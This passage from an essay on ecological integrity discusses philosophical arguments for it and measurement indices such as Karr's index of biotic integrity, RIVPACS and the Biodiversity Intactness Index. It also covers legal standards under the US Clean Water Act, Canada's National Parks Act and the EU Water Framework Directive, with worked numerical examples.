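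Scoville then gives reasons to value integrity apart from its usefulness. Places that have it are aesthetically rewarding, expose people to a world they did not make, and let wild animals live in their own way. He thinks these reasons, together with the practical ones, justify a long-term aim of restoring integrity to about half the Earth's surface. In 2015, protected areas covered about 15% of the land and 2.8% of the oceans. Serious competing reasons could override the aim, and Scoville acknowledges that much of the cost might fall on poor countries.

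These are good reasons to protect such places, but Rohwer and Marris could accept nearly all of them and still say that "integrity" is shorthand for a longer list of reasons. A wolf's interest in living as wolves do, for example, would be the same in a landscape full of introduced plants. Independence from people is closer to integrity, but Scoville also holds that maintaining integrity now takes considerable management, which makes a place less independent.

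Newman, in *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, notes that people can value a painting for its own sake, and that someone who destroys it may wrong them but does not wrong the painting. He accepts that ecosystems can have value in the same way. He thinks it unlikely that destroying an ecosystem wrongs the ecosystem itself, whatever anybody values, because ecosystems have no experiences, interests or unified welfare. Some theories allow other sources of value, but they would still have to explain what to do when values conflict. His example is a strictly protected rainforest whose managers forbid an Indigenous community to hunt or clear land there. The managers could know that both the forest and the community matter for their own sake and still not know whether to lift the ban.

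Whether ecosystems are wholes settles less about their value than either side suggests. People can treasure a ruined abbey for its own sake although most of it is missing, so ecosystems need not be wholes to have the weaker kind of value. Proving that they are wholes would not show that they have the stronger kind, because a carburettor is also a whole and that does not show it has such value.

### If managers named the values instead

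Dropping the word "integrity" would make some disputes clearer. A park agency that restores wolves "for integrity" gives opponents little to argue with except the word. If the agency says instead that wolves will let the aspen regrow, opponents can check that claim, and if it says that visitors want to see wolves, they can weigh that against local ranchers' losses.

But the substitutes would also change some decisions. A manager working for diversity would have less reason to restore fresh water to the Apalachicola estuary, and might plant other species in the salt marshes of the US east coast, some of which consist largely of a single native grass. Attachment to a familiar state can also conflict with integrity. People who first visited Yellowstone between 1940 and the 1990s knew it without wolves, so their attachment to the park as they knew it could be a reason not to bring wolves back.

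Hettinger and Throop saw this problem two decades before Rohwer and Marris. They point out that if diversity were valuable by itself, people could improve an ecosystem by adding large numbers of genetically engineered organisms. They would add wildness, meaning freedom from human influence and control, to the list. Wildness explains what is wrong with the engineered beach, but it also counts against the use of trucks and pens to return the wolves. Hettinger and Throop accept that other values sometimes outweigh wildness, so a manager would still have to decide how much wildness to give up to restore wolves.

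The substitute values explain the case of the Scioto less well. Seventy fish species from anywhere in the world could provide as much diversity, and perhaps as much complexity. Attachment does little to explain why people would want back species that had been missing for over a century, because hardly anyone alive had known them there. People who want those particular fish back care about the river's history. Rohwer and Marris could add history to their list of values, but a manager would then have to choose which part of that history to restore.

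## How integrity is turned into a number

After choosing a baseline, a manager still has to measure how far an ecosystem is from it. The best-known method for streams is Karr's index of biotic integrity, which scores a stream by its fish. Karr designed it for small and medium-sized streams in the American Midwest. Karr, Fausch and colleagues (1986), in *Assessing Biological Integrity in Running Waters*, favour fish because they live for years, feed at many levels of the food web and survive in all but the most polluted water.

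### Twelve ratings for one stream

Biologists net or electrically stun the fish in a stretch of stream, then identify and count them. They calculate twelve numbers, called metrics, from the counts. A metric gets 5 points if it is close to what they expect at a little-disturbed site on a stream of similar size in the same region, 3 if it is somewhat worse and 1 if it is much worse. The points add up to a score between 12 and 60.

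Karr and colleagues work through examples from three sites on the Embarras River in Illinois. The sample from the worst site, site X, contained only 14 fish.

| Metric | 5 points | 3 points | 1 point | Site X | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish species | 10 or more | 4–9 | 0–3 | 7 | 3 |
| Darter species | 3 or more | 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sunfish species | 2 or more | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Sucker species | 2 or more | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
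| Species intolerant of disturbance | 3 or more | 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Green sunfish, share of all fish | under 5% | 5–20% | over 20% | 14% | 3 |
| Omnivores | under 20% | 20–45% | over 45% | 50% | 1 |
| Insect-eating minnows | over 45% | 20–45% | under 20% | 0% | 1 |
| Fish-eaters | over 5% | 1–5% | under 1% | 14% | 5 |
| Number of fish | over 200 | 51–200 | 0–50 | 14 | 1 |
| Hybrids | 0% | up to 1% | over 1% | no data | 5 |
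| Diseased or deformed fish | up to 2% | 2–5% | over 5% | no data | 5 |
| **Total** | | | | | **32** |

Darters feed and breed on the stream bed, so silt harms them. Green sunfish multiply in degraded streams, and omnivores take over when particular foods become unreliable. Site X scored a total of 32, which is in the "poor" class (28 to 34). Site Y scored 40, which is fair, and site Z scored 54, which falls between the good and excellent classes.

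Site X had no data on hybrids or disease, so Karr and colleagues gave it 5 points on each of those two ratings, a convention that they admit makes degraded streams look healthier than they are. With 1 point for each, the site would have scored 24, between poor and very poor.

### Where judgement enters

To set the expected numbers of species, Karr's group plotted the number of fish species against stream size for 72 "least disturbed" sites along the Embarras. They drew a line by eye with about 95% of the sites below it, and divided the area under the line into thirds. A site in the top third gets 5 points. Because these were only the best sites left in the basin, species that had already vanished from the basin could not raise the line, and their absence does not lower a site's score.

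Experts also choose the metrics. Where a region has no darters, Karr and colleagues suggest counting sculpins, another group of bottom-dwelling fish. They would restrict the list of intolerant species to the 5 to 10% most sensitive, which biologists can identify by their steep declines since earlier surveys. Such a list reflects the damage a region has already suffered. In the Midwest it consists largely of fish harmed by silt, but in West Virginia it might favour fish harmed by mine runoff.

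Karr and colleagues reply that all measures of water quality depend on judgement, including limits on toxic chemicals, and that their index at least applies it systematically. That is fair, but it means two competent teams could score the same stream differently. They also warn against leaving the calculation to software. In their own monograph, the table of cut-offs for the Embarras has the row for the number of fish reversed, so a stream with almost no fish gets 5 points. A fish biologist would notice the error, but a program that followed the table would raise site X to 36 and lower site Z to 50.

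Raising the score is also easier than restoring the stream. Site Z had 311 fish but no fish-eaters, which lowered its score by 4 points. If somebody released 17 bass there and the surveyors caught them all, fish-eaters would make up just over 5% of the sample and the score would rise to 58, which counts as excellent. Karr and colleagues foresaw this trick and call it pointless if the fish are unlikely to survive.

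### Whether the scores track damage

Suter's complaint about "nonsense units" seems to apply here too, since converting darter counts and omnivore percentages to 5, 3 or 1 does not by itself make their total meaningful. Karr and colleagues treat the metrics as symptoms, much as a doctor takes blood pressure and white-cell counts as signs of health without supposing that health is their sum. On this view, the index works if it responds to damage identified in other ways.

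Index scores have fallen with human disturbance in several streams. In Copper Slough, an Illinois stream that receives treated sewage, scores were much lower below the treatment plant's outflow than above it while the plant chlorinated its wastewater. After chlorination stopped, the two stretches no longer differed statistically, and adding an expensive further stage of treatment did not raise scores. In West Virginia, scores fell as pollution from sewage and mines increased, with a correlation of about −0.55. *Biological Monitoring* (Karr and Chu 1997) reports scores from streams around Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming, on a version of the index with a maximum of 45. Nearly pristine streams scored 44, streams with light recreation nearby 41, those with heavy recreation 28, and urban streams in the town of Jackson 21.

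Some of this agreement comes from how the metrics are chosen. Karr and Chu advise researchers to keep only metrics that change consistently as human influence increases, so the total of those metrics will follow human influence at the sites used to choose them. Copper Slough is better evidence because the score changed after somebody removed a specific cause of damage.

The evidence supports using the index to rank streams. It doesn't show that a fall from 50 to 40 is as bad as a fall from 40 to 30, and Karr and colleagues accept that the scores have no absolute meaning. They would not count a difference of less than 4 points as a change. Scores also vary more over time at poor sites than at good ones, so a single visit is more likely to overrate a poor stream than to underrate a good one.

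### Predicting which animals should be there

RIVPACS, the River Invertebrate Prediction and Classification System, predicts which insects, snails and other invertebrates each site should have, instead of applying one set of cut-offs to all streams of a given size. British freshwater biologists began developing it in the late 1970s, and researchers in Australia and the United States have built similar models.

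Biologists first sample many little-disturbed sites and sort them into groups with similar animals. They then work out which physical features, such as altitude, slope and distance from the source, predict a site's group. For a new site, these features give the probability qₖ that it belongs to group k. If a family of animals occurs at a share fₖ of the sites in that group, the probability of finding it at the new site is

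p = Σ qₖ fₖ

Adding up p for all the families gives E, the number of families expected. O is the number of those families that surveyors find, and the score is O/E.

In this invented example, the model gives a stream a 75% chance of belonging to an upland group and a 25% chance of belonging to a lowland one.

| Family | Share of upland sites | Share of lowland sites | Probability here | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
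| Non-biting midges | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Small swimming mayflies | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.98 | yes |
| Net-spinning caddisflies | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.84 | no |
| Flat-headed mayflies | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.82 | no |
| Freshwater shrimps | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.71 | yes |
| Stoneflies | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.65 | no |
| Pond snails | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.35 | yes |

Many models leave out families with a probability of occurring below 0.5, because the absence of an unlikely animal is weak evidence of damage. The cut-off makes a large difference here. With the snails included, the stream scores 4/5.35, or 0.75. Without them, O is 3 and E is 5.00, so the same sample scores 0.60.

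The ratio is easier to interpret than a score of 32 out of 60. A stream that scores 0.60 lacks 40% of the families expected there, and the list shows which ones. European water law uses a ratio of the same general form. O/E ignores abundance, so a stream where every expected family survives in tiny numbers could still score 1. Modellers also have to choose predictors that people have not altered. If they used silt on the stream bed as a predictor, and ploughing had put the silt there, the model would predict silt-tolerant animals and the score would not reflect the damage.

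### What the global maps measure

Nobody can survey the animals of a whole continent this way, so global measures rely on maps and models. The Biodiversity Intactness Index (BII) is the average abundance of a region's native species compared with their abundance in an intact ecosystem. If R is the number of native species and Iₛ is the present abundance of species s divided by its reference abundance, then

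BII = (1/R) Σ Iₛ

In *A place-based assessment of biodiversity intactness in sub-Saharan Africa*, Clements, Biggs and colleagues (2025) use the time before modern industrial society, around 1700, as their reference. Hardly any population counts exist from then, so they use remote protected areas as a substitute where necessary. Present-day counts are also missing for most species. Two hundred experts therefore estimated how different groups of plants and animals fare under nine land uses, and Clements and colleagues combined the estimates with land-use maps.

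The global version of the index, from the Natural History Museum in London, uses a statistical model instead of expert estimates and takes little-disturbed sites as the reference. *Annual changes in the Biodiversity Intactness Index* applies this approach to tropical and subtropical forest regions, using maps of land use, population density and roads to predict the abundance and mix of species. Satellites can show farms, cities and cleared forest but can't count species, according to Vizzuality, a company that helps make such maps.

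In both versions, the index is meant to describe ecological condition, but the maps show human pressure and the damage expected from it. If a disease killed half the birds in an otherwise undisturbed forest, the score would stay the same. The museum's model also does not yet include climate change, though Purvis, De Palma and colleagues plan to add it (*The Biodiversity Intactness Index*, 2026). The financial data company Bloomberg already uses the museum's figures to summarize biodiversity risks for nearly 50,000 companies.

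The Forest Landscape Integrity Index measures pressure more openly. *Anthropogenic modification of forests* (2020) gives each patch of forest a score from 0 to 10:

FLII = (10/3) × (3 − min(3, P + Q + L))

P is the human pressure observed in the patch, Q is the pressure inferred from activity nearby, and L is the loss of connection to other forest. If these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the patch scores 6.7. The reference is forest with no detectable modification, which scores 10. *Scaling up area-based conservation to implement the Global Biodiversity Framework’s 30x30 target* (Robinson, LaBruna and colleagues, 2024) classes the index as a hybrid because it uses human pressure to model connectivity, a property of the forest itself.

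High integrity starts at 9.6, so the three penalties can total no more than 0.12. Only 40% of the world's remaining forest qualifies. The index covers only land that is still forest, so a country could raise its average by clearing its most degraded patches, unless the clearing harmed the surrounding forest enough to cancel the gain.

The Ecosystem Integrity Index, developed by the UN Environment Programme's World Conservation Monitoring Centre, covers all land and scores structure, composition and function separately. *Reconciling Different Forms of Ecological Integrity* (Mendez Angarita, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the three scores. Structure depends on how much people have modified a place and its surroundings. Function compares current plant growth, measured by satellite, with the growth a model predicts under natural conditions. Composition is a version of the BII, which Landler's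 *Compositional Integrity* also uses in a later implementation, so agreement between the two indexes is weak confirmation of either. Only the function score comes from observing the ecosystem itself. The reference is the natural state a place could support today, not its state at some past date.

### How far the maps disagree

Clements and colleagues estimate that sub-Saharan Africa retains 76% of its biodiversity intactness, while the global model gives 84%. The gap is much wider for Rwanda and Nigeria, which score 48% and 53% in the African assessment but over 90% in the global model. These countries have the highest share of cropland in the region, so the global figures are hard to believe. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* suggests that the model contained too little African data. The expert estimates used in the African assessment are more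 plausible, but Clements and colleagues could not check them against independent counts. They did find lower scores for species on the international list of threatened species, though that list also relies heavily on expert opinion.

The result also depends on how areas are weighted. The Natural History Museum put global intactness at 75% in 2020 when every square kilometre counted equally, but below 69% when more productive land counted for more.

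Mendez Angarita and colleagues compared nine global maps of integrity, all based at least partly on human pressure. They found that 73% of the world's land has high integrity on at least one map and less than 1% on all nine. The second figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, since few places would meet nine different standards and some of the thresholds were arbitrary. Almost 30% of land has high integrity on four or more maps. Still, the choice of map could decide whether a place gets protection. The Congo Basin, for example, generally rates highly on maps of composition but is mostly missing from the high-integrity areas on maps of structure.

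Fieldwork can settle some of these disputes. According to *An Introduction to NatureServe’s Ecological Integrity Assessment Method* (Faber-Langendoen, Nichols and colleagues, 2016), the US conservation organization NatureServe uses satellite data for a first assessment, quick field visits for a better one and intensive surveys where accuracy matters most.

### Adding, averaging or taking the worst

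The rule for combining the parts of a measure can matter as much as the data. Here are the three Embarras sites under four rules. The fourth rule divides the twelve ratings into three groups (species, feeding, and abundance and condition) and uses the lowest group average as the score.

| Rule | Site X | Site Y | Site Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 32 | 40 | 54 |
| Average | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
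| Lowest group average | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

A sum and an average rank sites in the same order if every site has the same number of metrics. Under both, site Z's other ratings make up for its having no fish-eaters. That absence lowers its sum by only 4 points, the smallest difference that Karr and colleagues would count as a change.

Taking the minimum exposes the missing predators, but it gives site Z the same score as site X, where almost everything has gone wrong. It is also sensitive to error. If each of the twelve metrics had an independent 5% chance of wrongly earning 1 point at a healthy site, about 46% of healthy sites would get the lowest possible score. Averaging within groups first makes such errors less damaging and keeps the three sites in order, but somebody has to decide which metrics belong together.

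The problem is worse when an average covers thousands of species. Africa's 76% includes large plant-eating mammals that have fallen to between 20% and 52% of their reference numbers. They barely affect the average because every species counts equally and there are few species of large mammal. If a savanna with 1,000 native species lost all 20 of its large mammal species and nothing else changed, its BII would be 98%. Species that thrive around people can also score up to 2, or twice their reference abundance. If 20 such species doubled in number, the savanna's BII would be 100% even though all its large mammals were gone.

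Using the minimum is more attractive when an index has only two components. The Map of Life's Species Habitat Index (SHI) averages the area and connectivity of each species' remaining habitat, but its developers note that taking the lower of the two would make the index more sensitive to change. A species that kept 90% of its habitat area but only 40% of its connectivity would score 65% on the average and 40% on the minimum.

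Assessors can report the individual ratings alongside the total, whatever rule they use to combine them. Karr and colleagues list all twelve ratings beside the total on their worksheet, so anyone who checks site Z's score of 54 can see that the fish-eaters are missing.

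## Integrity as a legal standard for waters and parks

An integrity score has legal force only if a law attaches consequences to it. In the United States the law came first. The Clean Water Act of 1972 has one stated objective, to "restore and maintain the chemical, physical and biological integrity of the Nation's waters", but Congress did not define integrity, and biologists spent much of the next two decades working out how to measure it.

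### How Ohio put a number on it

*Biological Integrity*, a short history by the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes a forum the agency held in 1975 to discuss the term. John Cairns proposed that a community has integrity if its structure and function are "characteristic of a particular locale or deemed satisfactory to society". Under this definition, a reservoir stocked with trout for anglers could qualify because society found it satisfactory, even if its community was not characteristic of the place. David Frey's rival definition, which compares waters with the region's natural habitat, became the working standard through the work of Karr and Dudley. In 1981 a team of government and academic scientists added that the reference for this comparison should come from several sites in the same ecoregion, an area with broadly similar land and climate.

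Ohio was the first state to try this in full. In 1983 and 1984, researchers divided it into five ecoregions and sampled 109 streams, concentrating on those that people had affected least. They took the median of these reference sites as the attainable condition. Ohio's agency later lowered the standard for warm-water streams to the 25th percentile, and in 1990 the state adopted numerical criteria based on more than 236 reference sites.

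Suppose eight reference streams score 36, 40, 42, 44, 46, 48, 50 and 54 on the index of biotic integrity. The median is 45 and the 25th percentile is 41, so a stream that scores 43 fails if the standard is the median and passes if it is the 25th percentile. The lower standard makes sense because the median would fail half of the reference streams themselves, but the Act gives no basis for choosing either percentile. Ohio's actual reference sites were the least disturbed it had left, so the state in effect defined integrity as the condition of its better present-day streams.

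Congress used the word again in 1997, still without defining it, when it required the government to maintain the "biological integrity, diversity, and environmental health" of the national wildlife refuges. Under a 2001 policy, the Fish and Wildlife Service, which runs the refuges, compares them with historic conditions, meaning those that staff believe existed before people substantially changed the landscape. The baseline for refuges is therefore in the past, whereas Ohio uses a present-day baseline for its streams. US forest planning rules use a range of past conditions. In 2024 the Service proposed a regulation on how refuges should meet the 1997 requirement.

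### Canada's definition, clause by clause

Canada's Parliament did define ecological integrity. The definition is in the Canada National Parks Act, which took effect in February 2001.

| Words of the Act | What they cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "a condition" | A state of the park | How far a park may fall short of it |
| "determined to be" | A finding that somebody has to make | Who makes it, and by what method |
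| "characteristic of its natural region" | A comparison with a region, not a date | Whether to use the region as it is now or before farms and roads |
| "likely to persist" | A forecast | For how long, and in what climate |
| "abiotic components" | Non-living parts, such as water, soil and ice | Which of them matter |
| "composition and abundance of native species and biological communities" | Which species live there, and in what numbers | When a species must have arrived to count as native |
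| "rates of change and supporting processes" | Processes such as fire and flooding | Which rates are acceptable |

The definition allows for change, so it is more realistic than one that requires a park to stay as it was. But "characteristic" and "likely to persist" can conflict. Glaciers are characteristic of the high Rocky Mountains, yet every park glacier that Parks Canada assessed in 2024 was declining. If a condition must be likely to persist to count as integrity, a mountain park may have no glaciated condition that qualifies. If the agency drops glaciers from the reference, the park can again be classed as having integrity even though its glaciers are still melting.

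A separate clause requires the Minister to give "first priority" to maintaining or restoring integrity in all aspects of park management. The previous law gave integrity first priority only in zoning and visitor management. Parliament widened the duty after a panel of scientists reported in 2000 that most national parks were in ecological trouble. *How Legal Design May Constrain the Power of Law* (Fluker, 2012) says the panel wanted Parks Canada to have the legal authority to refuse excessive human activity.

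### The winter road through Wood Buffalo

The first test came within months, and the leading ruling on it is the Federal Court of Appeal's *Canadian Parks and Wilderness Society v. Canada (Minister of Canadian Heritage)* (2003). Wood Buffalo National Park covers nearly 45,000 square kilometres of northern Alberta and the Northwest Territories, and has the world's largest herd of free-roaming bison. A local society wanted to build a 118 km road of packed snow and ice through the park. The road would be open about four months a year, carry about 20 vehicles a day and mostly follow the route of a road used until 1960. Its main users would be people in small, very isolated Indigenous communities.

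The Minister approved the road in May 2001. Her decision did not mention ecological integrity. She found only that the road was "not likely to cause significant adverse environmental effects", which is the test in a different statute. The Canadian Parks and Wilderness Society, a conservation group, asked the courts to overturn the approval.

Justice Evans, writing for all three appeal judges, agreed that the Minister should have named the integrity test but upheld her decision. He reasoned that leaving the test out of her written reasons did not prove she had ignored it, and that she could hardly have overlooked such a recent and much publicized duty. The society's lawyer argued that integrity was a higher standard than the absence of significant harm, but could not explain how much higher. Evans concluded that a failure to maintain integrity seemed to be one kind of significant harm, though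 one the Minister had to put first.

He then reasoned that if integrity is the first priority, there must be others, so the Minister could weigh the isolation of the park's residents against risks to its wildlife. The court would not reweigh these factors and would intervene only if her decision was "patently unreasonable", the most lenient test then available. Evans thought that Parliament was the main place to hold her to account. An environmental assessment had rated most of the risks as low, but not the spread of weeds. The road's builders had agreed to monitoring and other safeguards, and the Minister could close the road if something went wrong. Evans added that the approval would also have survived a stricter test of reasonableness.

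Fluker argues that the courts reduced integrity to one factor among many. He cites the trial judge's ruling that integrity need not be the "determinative factor" and that local people's interests could override it. He reads the Act literally, as requiring parks with little human presence or influence.

Suppose the park would score 90 for integrity without the road and 89 with it. If integrity always comes first, and other interests only break ties, the Minister must reject the road however much it would help the people who live there. She must also reject a campsite that would lower the score by a tenth of a point. If she instead has to keep the score above some threshold, such as 85, she may approve the road for the residents' sake. The ruling is closest to this second reading, which is more workable, but neither the Act nor the court sets a threshold. Fluker is right that this leaves the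 duty weak. If nobody outside the ministry may examine the weights, a court can't easily tell whether the Minister put integrity first.

The conservation group also feared a long series of small losses. Ten projects that each removed 2% of the caribou living in a park at the time might look insignificant individually, but together they would leave about 82% of the original herd. A duty to maintain integrity could prevent this if officials measured each project against the herd's size before the first one, but the Act does not require them to.

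The Supreme Court of Canada eventually overturned the road approval because of the Mikisew Cree First Nation's treaty rights to hunt and trap in the park, not because of the integrity clause. Fluker notes that the first judge to hear the First Nation's challenge relied partly on evidence that the road would break up habitat and harm wildlife. He also notes that Parks Canada argued in that case that hunting was incompatible with the park's integrity, but maintained in the other case that a road was not.

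Later challenges failed, as the conservation group's had. In 2014 the superintendent of Jasper National Park approved in concept tent cabins at Maligne Lake, although the park's management plan barred the release of new land for overnight commercial accommodation outside the town. Some of the land was under consideration as critical habitat for a threatened caribou herd. In 2016 a judge let the decision stand because it only allowed further study of the proposal. By then, environmental groups had lost every attempt to overturn a park decision on integrity grounds, according to Fluker's *Chronicles of the Canadian High Court of Environmental Justice*, a commentary written as the judgment of an imaginary court.

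### How Parks Canada scores its parks

Parks Canada has defined ecological integrity more precisely than the courts. Its staff choose a set of measures for each major ecosystem in a park, such as the size of an animal population, water quality or the spread of invasive plants. They compare each measure with thresholds and score it 2 for good, 1 for fair or 0 for poor. According to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Ecological integrity of national parks* (2025), an ecosystem is rated poor if a third or more of its measures are poor. Otherwise its rating depends on the average score.

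A forest with four good measures and two poor ones averages (4 × 2 + 2 × 0) / 6, or 1.33, but it is rated poor because exactly a third of its measures are poor. A forest with six fair measures averages only 1.00, yet the one-third rule does not apply to it. The rule therefore prevents good results from offsetting several poor ones, but it is sensitive to the choice of measures. If staff add a seventh measure to the first forest and it is good, the share of poor measures falls to 29% and the forest is no longer automatically rated poor, although nothing in it has changed.

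In 2024 Parks Canada assessed 119 ecosystems in 43 parks and rated 65 of them good, 33 fair and 21 poor. Over the previous five years 77 had been stable, 17 had improved and 24 had declined, with no trend available for one. The share that was stable or improving fell from 90% in 2016 to 80% in 2024. Environment and Climate Change Canada uses the Act's wording to describe an ecosystem that is good and stable as likely to persist, but five years of stability is weak evidence about a forest's future.

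The thresholds matter more than the arithmetic. Some depend on whether an animal population is near a "desirable" size, a word that is closer to Cairns's "satisfactory to society" than to "characteristic of its natural region". Where no threshold exists, staff use an interim one based on the historical variability in the records. Parks Canada began formally monitoring integrity only in 2008. If a park's records are not much older than that, damage from before they began may be counted as normal under the interim threshold.

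### Europe's ratio

The European Union's *Directive 2000/60/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000), usually known as the Water Framework Directive, gives officials less discretion. It uses the term "ecological status", which means much the same as ecological integrity, and it set a goal of good status for natural surface waters by 2015, with possible extensions.

Each country first sorts its waters into types. The simpler of two systems for rivers uses three bands of altitude, four sizes of catchment (the land that drains into the river) and three kinds of geology, which makes 36 possible types in each region. The country then sets a reference for each type by describing it "under undisturbed conditions". The values can come from a network of high-quality sites or from models, including models that reconstruct past conditions from historical records and ancient remains.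 If neither is possible, experts may use their judgement. The directive sets no date for the undisturbed state.

Biologists compare a river with its reference by means of the ecological quality ratio:

EQR = observed value / reference value

If an invertebrate index is 18 in a river whose type has a reference value of 24, the ratio of observed to reference value is 0.75. Countries divide the scale from 0 to 1 into five classes: high, good, moderate, poor and bad. Good status allows a "slight" deviation from undisturbed conditions.

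The river's ecological status is then its lowest result, a rule water managers call "one out, all out". If the plants are rated high, the invertebrates good and the fish moderate, the river's status is moderate. The table applies this rule to ecosystems with six measures rated on the Canadian scale.

| Six measures | Average | Parks Canada's rule | One out, all out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 good, 2 poor | 1.33 | Poor | Poor |
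| 5 good, 1 poor | 1.67 | Depends on the average | Poor |
| 6 fair | 1.00 | Depends on the average | Fair |

The European rule protects the weakest part of a river but can hide changes in the rest. Once the fish are rated poor, the invertebrates can fall from high to poor, or recover, without changing the overall class. The EU's Court of Justice addressed such hidden declines in 2015, in a case about deepening the Weser river in Germany. It held that a drop of one class in any element counts as deterioration, even if the river's overall class stays the same. If an element is already in the lowest class, any further decline counts. Legislators wrote this definition into the directive in 2026 and allowed countries to publish separate maps that show progress in individual elements. The same amendment added exemptions, including one for projects whose effects on living things disappear within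 three years.

Dammed and canalized rivers have a different reference. A country may designate a river as heavily modified if restoring it to good status would seriously harm uses such as power generation, navigation or flood protection, and if no significantly better way of meeting those needs is feasible at a reasonable cost. Officials then judge the river against the best condition it could reach with its alterations in place. A European river like the Colorado below Glen Canyon Dam could probably qualify, and the dam would become part of its baseline. This sensibly avoids an impossible goal, but it makes the choice of ecological reference depend partly on the value of the electricity.

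### Making countries agree

European countries use different biological indexes, so the same ratio can mean different things. The directive therefore requires intercalibration, in which countries test their methods on shared types of water and adjust the boundaries between classes. For example, experts choose sites they agree are on the border between good and moderate, and these sites help define "slight" in practice.

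The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/721* (2024) contains the results of the fourth round, which followed three that had left gaps. The aim is for a river to get the same class whichever country's method biologists use. For invertebrates in small and medium-sized limestone rivers in the Alps, the boundary between good and moderate is 0.354 in France, 0.60 in Austria, Germany and Slovenia, and 0.73 in Italy. Each number belongs to a different index, so the lower French boundary doesn't show that France is more lenient. Some other methods couldn't be compared for technical reasons, such as countries having no river types in common, and those countries still use their own boundaries.

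Intercalibration can make countries' standards consistent, which matters when the countries share a river. But the common standard may still be wrong, because species that vanished before the first surveys may be missing from every country's reference, as they were on the Embarras.

Krueger and Linton (2021), in *The construction of reference conditions under the EU Water Framework Directive*, go further and want to abandon reference conditions. They argue that all water now shows traces of human activity, and that the technical work of building a reference hides choices from those who have to live with the results. Bouleau and Pont (2015), in *Did you say reference conditions*, describe a related criticism, that the line between natural variation and human effects is increasingly artificial.

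Krueger and Linton's main example, set out in *The construction of reference conditions under the EU WFD*, is phosphorus in British rivers. Scientists chose sites minimally affected by people, then built a model to predict a river's natural phosphorus level from its altitude and alkalinity. The model explained 45% of the variation, which is typical for such work but leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one river. Where it predicted less than 7 micrograms of phosphorus per litre, the scientists raised the figure to 7, because some predictions were close to the lowest level a laboratory can detect. They also limited the range of altitude and alkalinity that the model could use. Without these adjustments, the phosphorus results would have contradicted the biological ones in some low-alkalinity rivers.

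The floor of 7 micrograms seems fairly harmless, since a target too low to measure reliably is of little use. Alkalinity is a more serious problem. Sewage, industrial effluent and farm runoff can all raise it, and the model may then set too lax a standard for another pollutant. Better predictors could reduce that error without giving up references.

Krueger and Linton want those who care about the water to help set targets openly, river by river. This would make the choices easier to see, but it would also favour whoever turned up to the meetings. A farming valley might choose a phosphorus level that suited its farmers but not a town downstream. A shared reference gives the town something to appeal to, even if experts had to make many judgements to produce it.

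The directive may soon change. The Commission announced in December 2025 that it would revise the directive, and in September 2026 environmental groups complained to the European Ombudswoman that the Commission had not gathered enough evidence first, according to Wetlands International Europe's *Our complaint to the Ombudswoman* (2026). A week later the Commission's president announced a new European water initiative. EurEau (2026), which represents water companies, welcomed the announcement but was still waiting for details.

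### Restoration targets and the global goal

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1991 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Nature Restoration Regulation, extends such targets to land and sea. For the habitats it protects, good condition includes a high level of ecological integrity, judged by structure, functions and typical species. Each government also works out how much of each habitat its country should have. This "favourable reference area" is the minimum the habitat needs to survive in the long term, taking account of where it used to occur and how the climate is likely to change.

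Suppose a country has 600 square kilometres of heathland and decides that 1,000 are necessary. It has to start re-establishing heath on at least 30% of the missing 400, or 120 square kilometres, by 2030, on 240 by 2040 and on all 400 by 2050. The 1,000 figure is a forecast of what the habitat needs, so the country need not recover all the heath it had in 1800. A government that expects 800 square kilometres to be enough has to re-establish half as much. The regulation came into force in August 2024, and EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1991* (2024) gives the end of 2033 as the date for its review.

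The Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which almost all the world's governments adopted in 2022, is much vaguer. Its first goal for 2050 is to maintain, enhance or restore the "integrity, connectivity and resilience of all ecosystems". The framework does not define integrity or name a baseline year. Global maps of integrity disagree so much that two governments could both report success for forests in very different condition.

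### What agencies and courts have to supply

The three older laws can be compared using the six things that a usable target has to fix.

| Item | Clean Water Act | Canada National Parks Act | Water Framework Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | Agencies and states choose | Broad list in the Act; Parks Canada picks the measures | List in the directive; countries pick the indexes |
| Reference | Ohio chose its least-affected streams | Natural region; Parks Canada sets the thresholds | Undisturbed conditions; countries choose sites, models or experts |
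| Distance | State indexes | Good, fair or poor | Ratio from 0 to 1 |
| Combination | States decide | One-third rule, then the average | Lowest result decides |
| Tolerance | Ohio chose the 25th percentile | Minister's judgement | "Slight" deviation, with boundaries from intercalibration |
| Revision | Agencies and states decide | No rule in the definition | New rounds of intercalibration |

Judges have to decide how closely to examine an agency's choices and who has to prove harm. In the Wood Buffalo case, these questions mattered more than the definition of integrity, because the court deferred to the Minister and faulted the conservation group for not specifying in its written argument how the road would degrade the park. The Weser ruling gave European judges a firmer test, because a court can check whether a project will lower the status of a river's fish from good to moderate without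 deciding how much fish matter compared with shipping.

Canada's Parliament could adopt a similar rule and forbid any project that lowers one of a park's measures by a class. Under such a rule, a court could have asked whether the winter road would lower the caribou measure from good to fair. But Parks Canada would still set the threshold between those classes, and one of its own officials, acting for the Minister, approved the road.

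## How the choice of starting point changes the verdict

Thresholds like Parks Canada's compare an ecosystem with an earlier state, so an agency can change the result by choosing a different date. Suppose a fish stock fell from 100,000 tonnes in 1900 to 40,000 in 1970 and 20,000 in 2000, and has since grown back to 30,000. The stock is now at 30% of its 1900 level, 75% of its 1970 level and 150% of its 2000 level.

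| Starting year | Stock then (tonnes) | Today's stock as a share of it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 100,000 | 30% | Ruin |
| 1970 | 40,000 | 75% | Decline |
| 2000 | 20,000 | 150% | Recovery |

All three percentages are correct, but they can lead to different decisions. If the law closes a fishery whenever its stock is below half the baseline, this fishery must close under the 1900 baseline, which sets the threshold at 50,000 tonnes, but may stay open under the other two, which set it at 20,000 and 10,000 tonnes.

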